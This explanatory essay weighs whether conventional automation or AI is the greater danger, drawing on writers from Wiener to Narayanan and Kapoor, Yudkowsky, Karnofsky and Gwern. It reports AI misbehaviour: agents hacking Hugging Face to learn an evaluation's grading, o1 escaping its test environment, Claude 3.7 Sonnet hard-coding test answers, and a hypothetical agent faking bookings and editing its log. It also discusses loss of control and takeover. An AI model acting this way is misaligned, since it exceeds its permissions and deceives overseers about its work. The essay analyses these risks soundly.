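# Whether ordinary automation makes computers dangerous before general AI exists

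## What the claim says, and what counts as AI

A robocaller is a program that dials telephone numbers from a list, plays a recording to whoever picks up, and transfers the call if the person presses 1. It follows the same steps on every call. An AI agent can do the job by holding the conversation itself. It processes what the person says, composes an answer, tries a different story if the person hesitates, and picks a time to call back. A swindler can use either tool, and in both cases a human chose the crime and keeps the money.

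Cases like the robocaller have persuaded some people that computers become dangerous because humans program them to do harm, such as defrauding people, watching them, or aiming weapons. On this view, the danger requires no AI, comes before any danger from AI, and makes up most of the total. Opponents agree that ordinary programs do a great deal of damage, but they point out that a program like the robocaller has no goals of its own. It doesn't deceive anyone on its own account, and it poses no threat to the swindler who runs it. They hold that AI adds the danger of a machine that does have goals and could work against its operator as well as the victim.

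### Four claims in one

The view that ordinary automation is the main danger bundles four claims, and each can be true or false whatever happens to the others.

The claim about order is that conventional tools for harm mature before general AI does. This is almost certainly true, since harmful programs are already in use, unless general AI already exists too. A stricter version, which has to be checked field by field, is that programs that follow written rules did the harm before programs that learn from data did.

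The claim about share is that conventional tools already account for most of the danger. The fact that these tools came first is not evidence for this. Muskets came centuries before nuclear weapons, but that doesn't make them the bigger threat.

The claim about cost is that conventional tools are often cheaper for the same end. Tools should be compared by their cost per success, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of working. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a robocall costs 1 cent and takes in one person in 10,000, while a call by an AI agent costs 50 cents and takes in one person in 100. The robocall is fifty times cheaper per call, but each victim costs the swindler $100 by robocall and $50 by agent. Reaching the same harmful end with a different tool is called substitution. Where a rule-based substitute costs about the same per success, keeping AI away from criminals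 prevents little harm.

The claim about kind is that conventional tools have no goals of their own, and hardly anyone disputes it. People who blame the programmer conclude that the human is the whole problem, while those who worry about AI see the lack of goals as a safety feature that could go away.

### What the words mean

Conventional automation means programs that follow explicit rules people wrote, with nothing learned from data. The robocaller and spreadsheets are examples. A learned system is a program whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning, whether for one task or many. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the EU's AI Act covers, give a spam filter as an example. People label emails as spam or not spam, the training procedure finds the features that go with each label,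 and the finished program sorts new mail by those features. A mail program that bins every message containing the word "lottery" does the same job more crudely, by conventional automation.

An AI agent is a learned system that chooses its own steps after people give it a goal and tools. The conversational caller is an example. Its goal might be to obtain a bank transfer, and its tools might be a phone line, a synthetic voice and a web browser.

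General AI, roughly the same thing as "true AI" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. There is no undisputed example, though some people put forward GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This definition is close to the fourth of five levels of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed and that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. An agent at level four operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains, and one at level five does so across all of them. "General-purpose AI" is a looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so a chatbot can be general-purpose and still do many of those tasks worse than a person.

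An actuator is the part through which a computer acts on the world, such as a missile launcher, a payment system or a door lock. A robocaller's actuator is the telephone line. Much of the argument is about whether the danger comes from the actuator or the program behind it, as in the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's thought experiment about armed drones.

Danger itself has two measures. Realised harm has already happened, and somebody can count it, like the money that victims of robocalls lost last year. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm (h) multiplied by its probability (p), added up:

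expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose one machine kills ten people every year, while a second has killed nobody but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million, an expected toll of 100 a year. The first machine causes all of the realised harm but only one eleventh of the expected harm. Whether the claim about share holds therefore depends on the measure, and expected harm depends on a probability that nobody can read from past records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates risks of general-purpose AI that already have documented harms from those that remain uncertain but could be severe.

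Marginal risk is the danger a new tool adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If robocalls would have found 100 victims and an AI agent finds 130, the agent's marginal harm is 30 victims, although a newspaper might well attribute all 130 to the agent.

A deceptive goal is an aim that a system itself pursues and hides from the people who run it. A scam recording does not have one, because its lies serve the swindler's aim and the swindler knows about them. Suppose instead that a firm uses a calling agent to book appointments, after training that rewarded bookings. The agent invents bookings, then edits its call log so that the firm will not notice. Inventing the bookings would not require an unusual system. The European Commission already accepts that a system's objectives can be implicit, can arise from its training data or its environment, and can differ from the purpose its provider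 intended. Evidence is needed to establish whether real systems also hide what they are doing, as this agent does by editing the log.

### Where people draw the line

The word "AI" settles little, because its use keeps moving. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, tells the history. John McCarthy coined the term in the 1950s, when the ambition was a machine with the whole range of human intelligence. Over the next fifty years people applied it to chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. In 2001 some researchers who wanted the old ambition back were looking for a book title. They turned down "Real AI", and then Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article about automated arms production and the risks of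 technology. Hardly anyone had noticed.)

The meaning of "AI" can narrow as well as widen. Once a technique works reliably, people tend to stop calling it AI and start calling it software, which researchers call the AI effect. Early researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence, and minimax, which searches through moves on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, was a standard AI technique. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) lists chess programs that rely on minimax alone among the systems that the European Commission does not count as AI. This relabeling skews the argument about danger, because people attribute the harm done by old, working techniques to automation and only new or hypothetical harm to AI.

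Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but not systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". This distinction doesn't quite match the one between learned systems and conventional automation. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although human experts supplied their knowledge and the programs learned nothing from data. It also excludes some systems that use linear or logistic regression, which are fitted to data. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, finds no obvious logic in which examples are included and which are excluded. Under the definitions used here, an expert system is conventional automation, whatever its legal status.

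Three simpler lines turn up in argument, and five systems show how far apart they are.

| System | "Anything learned is AI" | "Only general systems are AI" | "Only systems with goals of their own are AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Spam filter (trained) | AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Face recognition | AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Chatbot (on a large language model) | AI | Disputed | Doubtful |
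| AI agent | AI | Disputed | Disputed |

The landmine is on the list because it has no computer, only a fuse and a pressure plate, yet it kills with nobody present to decide. So acting without a human is not enough to make something AI by any of these lines. The spam filter is a harder case than its row suggests, because it has an objective in the European Commission's sense, which is to make few sorting errors. If that counted as a goal of its own, the goals line would include nearly every system that learns. A goal of its own has to mean an aim that the operator did not choose and that the system keeps pursuing by new means when circumstances change. A chatbot that answers a message and stops shows little sign of this. An agent keeps pursuing an aim, but normally one that its operator supplied, and the dispute is over whether it also acquires others.

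Whether the whole claim is true depends on what counts as AI. If only general systems count, then a false arrest after a face-recognition error and a scam run on a chatbot are both harms from ordinary automation. The claim about share is then true because of how the harms are classified, since nearly every harm on record involves something less than general AI. If any learned system counts, those same cases become harms from AI, and the claim about share has to be settled by counting. If AI means a system with goals of its own, the claim about kind is true by definition, because a program that acquired a goal would no longer be ordinary. A test that could come out either way has to compare the harm from written rules with the harm from learned systems, and determine separately which systems, if any, have goals.

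### Danger from the program and danger from the actuator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies computer-related dangers rather than types of program. It defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a computer-related danger that comes "primarily" from how intelligent the program is, and not from whichever actuators it can use at the start. The paper distinguishes this from several other hazards. An infrastructure failure hazard is the risk that an information system malfunctions, by accident or under attack. In an infrastructure misuse hazard, the system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a twenty-first-century Stalin whose security service searches through citizens' old emails and search queries. A robot hazard comes from physical capabilities, such as those of a driverless vehicle that carries explosive missiles and can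 launch them on its own initiative.

Most of the case against ordinary automation concerns what Bostrom called misuse. His definition of an AI hazard suggests a rough test, which is whether the danger remains when the program's actuators change. A robocaller is harmless without its phone line, but an AI agent that loses its line may carry on by email. That is a small step towards an AI hazard, though most of the danger still comes from the intent of the swindler using the agent. Bostrom's extreme case was a superintelligence confined to a text interface, which might hack or talk its way out and then gain actuators by persuading humans to act for it. He thought that a program would have to be very advanced before its own ingenuity made it a significant threat.

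The definition's weak spot is the word "primarily". A missile with learned target recognition is dangerous because of both its warhead and its program, and the definition gives no way to divide the danger between them. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, cite Bostrom's definition just after quoting an older passage that treats the danger as a matter of degree. According to that passage, it would take only one serious design flaw in the software that runs stock trading, nuclear power plants or traffic lights to cause a disaster. Deliberately harmful software, such as viruses and worms, adds to the danger, and malware with real intelligence would pose risks that existing malware does not.

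### Whether general AI already exists

By late 2026 a fair number of people say that general AI has arrived. A Comment in *Nature* made the academic case early in the year, and Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes it at length. The Comment informally defines general AI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and concludes that such systems exist. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, answers that this confuses high benchmark scores with intelligence. It keeps Legg and Hutter's older definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and finds no evidence that any system meets that original standard.

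That exchange came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. After the release, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. In November the dispute turned to superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared superintelligence was here after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, worked out with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied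 that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, and that robots cannot match an eight-year-old. His examples concern the physical world, so they count for less against a definition based on cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* likewise says that physical skill adds to generality but is not required for it.

The claim about order does not depend on whether general AI arrived in September 2026, because robocallers and computer worms came decades earlier. If general AI did arrive then, the claim about share is less certain, because it would have to cover a technology with only a few months' record of actual harm.

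## The case that ordinary automation is the main danger

The best-known writers on this side each hold only part of the claim. Some argue that a particular harm doesn't require AI. Others worry that people cannot reliably control even ordinary software. This is a different complaint because the programmers they have in mind meant no harm.

### Killer drones with and without AI

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined a cheap little 3-D printed drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many of these drones that nobody can track them all down, and people start dying at random. In the other, an AI system takes over 3-D printers and sends out the same drones on its own initiative. Lanier asked whether the difference matters and answered that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", and that with enough drones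 even an utterly random process could be behind them.

He also thought that no algorithm that existed in 2014 was good enough to run such a campaign. Better algorithms could change that, but the point about the actuator would still hold, because neither the teenagers nor the AI can use drones they can't get hold of.

Lanier's alternative to AI is a person, though, and he doesn't discuss what software the teenagers use. He also doesn't treat learned systems as harmless. He complains about recommendation engines whose users cannot tell measurement from manipulation, and about translation services that depend on the work of millions of human translators and don't pay them. Both complaints are about AI under the definitions used here.

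In December 2017, campaigners had just released a film about "slaughterbots", swarms of small drones that hunt people down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in a short post that month that engineers could build such drones without anything that practitioners would now call AI or machine learning. As evidence, he noted that earlier engineers had built precise cruise missiles, and had sent astronauts to the Moon and back, without either. If conventional techniques can replace AI in weapons, a ban on AI would not prevent these weapons, because their makers would build them without it.

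Someone objected that Apollo did use machine learning, because its navigation relied on Kalman filters, which use Bayesian statistics. A Kalman filter estimates a quantity that instruments measure imperfectly, such as a spacecraft's distance from Earth. It predicts the distance from the equations of motion, takes in a measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

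K is the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter closes, and it is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. With a prediction of 100,000 km, a measurement of 100,040 km and a K of 0.25, the new estimate is 100,010 km. Brooks called the objection silly because the filter estimates a state without first learning from a dataset. That seems right, so the filter counts as conventional automation here too. But his wording also helps him somewhat, because he only has to avoid what people call AI today, and the AI effect has already moved many old techniques out of that category.

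### What substitution leaves open

Lanier and Brooks both argue that attackers could substitute ordinary automation for AI, but the reverse is also true. Suppose attackers could kill 100 people with drones guided either by AI or by written rules. If one kind of guidance were banned, they could use the other and still kill 100 people. Each tool's marginal risk is zero as long as the other is available, so if this means AI isn't the main danger, the same is true of ordinary automation. To compare their dangers, we need to know which tool attackers actually use and which harms only one of them can cause.

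The claim about order doesn't follow either. Cruise missiles are evidence that conventional guidance came first for that kind of weapon. But perhaps engineers could have built slaughterbots without AI, even if nobody ever did.

Brooks had separately defended a view close to the claim about kind. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that malevolence requires intention and an understanding of people, and that machines were nowhere near having either. He thought the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, might have more volition than any other robot, yet it could not distinguish a human from any other obstacle. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arising in the next few hundred years, and said that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. His argument covers all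 AI of the time, including learned systems, so it doesn't favour conventional programs over them. It is also a forecast, whereas the substitution argument would still hold if machines developed intentions, provided that people could do the same damage without such machines.

### Software that nobody can correct in time

An older criticism is that automation can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it acts faster than they can work out what it is doing. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should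 have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that automata that did not learn were "probably already in use" for push-button war.

He only partly supports the claim, however, because machines that learn worried him most. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs of the time could outplay the people who had programmed them, and he expected armies to train similar machines on war games. If the game's scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He also rejected the popular assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in.

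Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, added a moral argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that people should not leave certain decisions to computers, even if computers could make them, and that institutions already relied on large programs that nobody fully understood. One of his examples closely fits the claim about human intent. When the Nixon administration secretly bombed Cambodia, the Pentagon used computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones for officials to read. People planned the deception, and the program carried it out. But Weizenbaum was arguing about responsibility, and he did not rank these dangers against those of a future general AI.

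The software engineer David Parnas gave the most technical version of this argument. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985), he explained why nobody could trust the program that would run the battle. In a well-designed analogue machine, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can test some points and infer what happens between them. They can't rely on this with software, because it can occupy an enormous number of states, and one untested combination can make it fail completely.

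Programmers normally correct errors in software while it is in use. Parnas recalled colleagues travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers could not do this with a missile defence, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions and the war would be over too quickly for repairs. The system would also have to tell warheads from decoys without its designers knowing the characteristics of either.

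John McCarthy disputed the principle in his draft *Computing for SDI* (1985), writing that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That answers the claim that verification is impossible, but Parnas also had a more practical difficulty in mind. A proof can only show that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew how to write a specification they could trust for this system.

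Parnas expected no help from AI and said he trusted "heuristic" AI programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. He meant expert systems and similar programs built on rules of thumb. These count as conventional automation in this report, so his distrust of them isn't evidence about learned systems. His argument supports the view that ordinary software can be dangerous in a high-stakes role, but not the view that the danger comes from people who program computers to do harm.

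### AI as a normal technology

The main present-day version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the AI model, at the points where an attack reaches its victims. For example, a criminal who uses AI for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) might scan social media for people who have revealed personal details, have a model write each of them a persuasive email, and then exploit the accounts he gains access to. Marketing departments also write persuasive emails, and the harm here comes from combining the steps, which happens in the criminal's own code, where the model has no access to it. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the attack whether a person or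 a model wrote the message.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI may help a terrorist, but so does the internet, and either way the terrorist still needs materials and equipment that the authorities can control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent on a huge scale, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the matter. They give more weight to inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which come from people and organisations using AI for their own interests.

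Of these writers, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to arguing that ordinary automation is the main danger, but they still fall short of it. They compare human misuse of AI with AI that escapes control, not conventional programs with learned ones. They also explicitly exclude military AI, which is Lanier's and Brooks's central example. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and that existential threats are a valid worry.

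Kapoor and Narayanan's later work concedes more to the other side. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they pointed out that society has absorbed dangerous automation before. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Fuzzers, which bombard software with unexpected inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders made good use of them. But they also admitted that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Attackers can adopt new technology faster than businesses because they don't have to reorganise their work around it.

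In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had permitted. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The incident fits poorly with the phishing argument, in which a criminal combines harmless steps into an attack, because here the agents combined the steps themselves. The paper presents its position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

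### The argument in full

Put together from these parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. A computer can do harm only through an actuator, or through people who act on its output.
2. A conventional program has no goals of its own, so when it does deliberate harm, a person chose that harm.
3. For most harmful ends, people can already get the same result with conventional programs, at a similar cost per success.
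4. People were using conventional programs for such ends before general AI existed, and they still do.
5. The harms that only AI makes possible are too small or too unlikely to add much to the total.

Conclusion: ordinary automation in human hands is the main danger.

Lanier makes the point about actuators, and Brooks makes the one about substitution. The history of worms supports the claim about order. The claim about share depends on the fifth premise, which nobody quoted here establishes. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of AI catastrophe speculative, but a speculative risk could be zero or large. They also hold that probability estimates for AI risk have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. If they are right, people who put a high number on AI catastrophe are guessing, and so is anyone who says its expected harm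 is small.

### Who owns the actuator's danger?

If the drone is what makes Lanier's scenario deadly, the scenario is no more evidence of danger from ordinary automation than from AI, so the conclusion above doesn't follow from it. A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that the main danger is what people connect computers to. That claim is reasonable, but it no longer implies that one kind of program is more dangerous than another.

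The defender could instead argue that the program matters because an actuator is useless without guidance. This is true of many weapons, and even Lanier's random process needs a great many drones to make up for its lack of aim. But a learned system might provide better guidance than written rules, so this reply makes AI relevant to the danger again.

The actuator argument also works better for some actuators than for others. A missile launcher has few innocent uses, and a government can restrict who has one. Fraudsters use telephones and payment systems, which everyone needs, so a fraudulent call differs from an ordinary one mostly in the intent and the program behind it. In Lanier's second scenario, the AI takes over other people's printers, so keeping the drones scarce means securing every printer it could break into. Lanier could fairly answer that teenagers can hack printers too and that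 the same security measures would stop both, though that would not settle whether a malevolent AI would be worse than malevolent teenagers.

### One target or a hundred thousand

Substitution can hold for a single victim but fail for many. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a swindler pays a person $60 to research each target and write a convincing message, while an AI agent costs $5,000 to set up and 50 cents per target after that. Assume the messages are equally convincing. The human is far cheaper for a single target, but the agent is cheaper beyond about 84. For 100,000 targets, the human work costs $6 million and the agent $55,000. A form letter would be cheaper still, but it can't be tailored to each person.

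A drone can hit a building using only map coordinates, because the building stays where it is. People move around and look like one another, so an attack on a particular person requires a human or a program to recognise the target. One person can steer one drone, but sending ten thousand drones after ten thousand chosen victims requires either many operators or a program that can recognise people.

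Worms are the best reply to this. They spread to huge numbers of computers without any learning, because the computers shared the same flaws and a single written rule worked on all of them. Conventional programs can therefore substitute for AI at scale when the targets are alike, but this gets expensive when each target has to be found or persuaded separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about downstream defences also helps, since a bank can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a person or an AI talked the customer into it. That is a reason to think society can limit the harm, but it doesn't show that conventional programs could have done the same harm for the same money.

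### Regulating uses and actuators

These present-day writers all recommend roughly the same policy of regulating what people do with computers and what they connect them to, while leaving the algorithms mostly alone. Brooks would ban what objectionable weapons do, whatever technique they use. Lanier wants society to stop killer drones from proliferating, and regards talk of dangerous algorithms as a way of avoiding that political problem. Narayanan and Kapoor favour rules on use over rules on development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, track dangerous materials, pay people who report security flaws, and help hospitals and small agencies test their own defences.

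They also have a historical argument against controlling the tools. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked somewhat better, though at enormous cost, because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that the models anyone can download are a few months behind the most capable ones, so restricting the best models would give defenders little extra time.

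In 2017 Brooks challenged advocates of AI regulation to name one explicit change in behaviour they wanted. They have since named several, including licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing models for anyone to download, so his complaint that nobody has proposed anything no longer applies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose both measures because of concerns about enforcement, liberty and the concentration of power.

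The policy makes most sense when a person has chosen a harmful use, because regulators can forbid that use and punish that person. It is less clear how the policy would have helped with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was running an evaluation, which almost no rule about permitted uses would prohibit, and the agents did the hacking along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger cybersecurity to protect against misaligned AI as well as criminals, but that places the burden on the company being attacked, which in this case had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

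## The case that AI adds a danger of a different kind

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, treats her remark as an early form of the mistaken belief that AI can't come up with new plans. But her remark is close to right about ordinary programs, and the case for a separate danger from AI starts there.

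What a robocalling program can do depends on its owner's skill, attention and intent. It can use only the tricks he knows. When telephone companies block his numbers, it keeps dialling uselessly until he changes the program, and he can switch it off if he loses his nerve.

Taken literally, Lovelace's description is too strong even for conventional automation. A minimax chess program follows written rules but plays moves its author would never have found. Still, it chooses only among the legal moves, which its author listed in advance. Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent with a command line and an internet connection, because it might do almost anything a person can do with a computer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test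 environment to fix tests that didn't work. An ordinary program would probably have stopped with an error message.

### Aims that nobody chose

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their book's argument that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it. The argument begins with the fact that engineers don't write these systems' behaviour themselves, but run a training process that strengthens whatever scores well. If cheating scores well and nobody catches it, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic and its users wanted working programs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but training had in effect aimed it at passing tests, and it sometimes passed them by writing in the expected answers.

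An AI with the wrong aim can be dangerous without hating anyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine's intelligence wouldn't guarantee that it was kind. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help the machine achieve whatever goal it had.

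LeCun rejects this last step. He argues that evolution gave people the desire to control resources, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He adds that engineers would have to be extremely talented, yet stupid enough to leave out obvious safeguards, to make a robot so effective that it destroys everything between itself and a cup of coffee. Yampolskiy answers that LeCun ignores research suggesting that such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons, without anyone programming them in.

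Engineers mostly can't open a trained model and edit its aims, which makes LeCun's safeguards harder to add. But Yampolskiy's answer only gives a reason why seeking control would be useful to a machine with a goal, without establishing how strongly any real system would seek it. A review in Lawfare likewise calls the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the aims people intend, whether an AI with other aims could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

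The claim that AI adds a different kind of danger requires much less than the book's conclusion. It requires only that some systems pursue aims nobody chose and use methods nobody specified, even if people can still stop them.

### Malevolent machines and malevolent people

Lanier asks whether it matters if teenagers or an AI sent the drones. His question is a version of an objection that Yampolskiy calls "Malevolent AI is not worse than Malevolent Humans".

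He gives three reasons to reject it. A more intelligent attacker can do more harm. It is also harder to defeat, because the people and resources that are often enough to stop a human criminal may not be enough. And because its thinking probably differs from ours, it may find ways of causing harm that nobody has prepared for.

The first two depend on the AI being more capable than the people it replaces. A clumsy AI with a thousand drones is less dangerous than a competent terrorist with the same thousand. The third could apply sooner, since an attacker can be strange without being brilliant. He leaves out a practical difference, which is that police rely on criminals' fear of prison and on accomplices who talk.

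Yampolskiy concedes more to the other side than his paper's title suggests. He answers the idea that people can always turn a dangerous AI off with the example of the computer virus, which he counts as a malevolent AI of very low capability. Since a virus can be conventional automation, putting it on the same scale as a rogue AI makes the difference look like one of degree. He also says the strongest argument against people who dismiss AI risk is that someone might design a malevolent AI on purpose, which is a danger from human intent. He leaves for later work the objection that malevolent use of AI is "a human problem, not a computer problem". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) agree that even a completely benign machine is a disaster in the wrong hands.

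This means that the people who worry most about AI also think misuse can do harm. But there is still a difference, which *AGI isn't just a technology* points out, between something that decides to kill you and plans how to do it, and something that kills you by accident or because a person misused it.

### Karnofsky's proposal to build only tools

If the danger comes from machines that choose and carry out their own steps, perhaps nobody needs to build them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), where he accused the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

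His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum page that reprints this part of his essay, gives his definition. Both designs begin with the same calculation:

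A* = the action with the highest predicted score on P, given the data D

A tool then explains A* to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out A*. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step after it, so they can choose whether the program explains A* or carries it out. He saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, and tricking the user would serve no purpose.

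*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the point about deception more precise. Suppose a factory owner wants more paperclips. One program searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if he followed it. Another searches for the message that would lead to the most paperclips if he read it. The second search can favor a misleading message, because a persuasive lie may score higher than the truth. The first has no such bias, because a plan's score doesn't depend on whether it appeals to him. He could still miss something terrible in the plan, but the program would not have hidden it from him.

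According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the debate, Yudkowsky replied that tool AI has similar problems of specification and safety. One is explaining the tool's answers. If you ask a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. They have to take the answer on trust, so the tool's designers might tell it to prefer answers that people can understand, or predictions that come true.

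That creates new ways to go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from another forum member, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him he will certainly die soon. He believes it and kills himself, so the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky used the example to show that "just give advice" is an English phrase, and that somebody has to turn it into a mathematical definition of good advice. He didn't claim that this particular failure would happen.

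Bostrom also worried that a tool whose search is powerful enough to find very creative plans may find dangerous ones, and he thought a strong enough search would behave much like a goal. One member of the reading group answered that he could pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for solutions meeting a set of written conditions, and predict exactly what it would do next. He was more worried about searches inside neural networks, where he couldn't do this. His answer supports the view that learned systems carry a danger that conventional ones don't, but it is about how well people can inspect a program and provides little evidence about whether the program has goals.

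Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents holds up against much of this criticism. Nobody in the exchange showed that a tool would be as dangerous as an equally capable agent, and a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* who made Yudkowsky's argument about mathematics did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. The stronger objection is that people won't limit themselves to tools.

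### Taking the human out of the loop

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when you improve one part of it. If a person takes up a fraction h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person's step takes a fraction h of a process's original time, speeding up the machine's step can never make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.1, so the process is not quite twice as fast. But once the program needs only a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the process 101 times faster. Each improvement in the machine therefore gives the firm a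 stronger reason to remove the person.

In "advanced chess", where human players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

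His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool, so in principle it should never do worse. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the answer may well be a plan that the AI carries out itself, because the AI is one of the most useful resources the person has.

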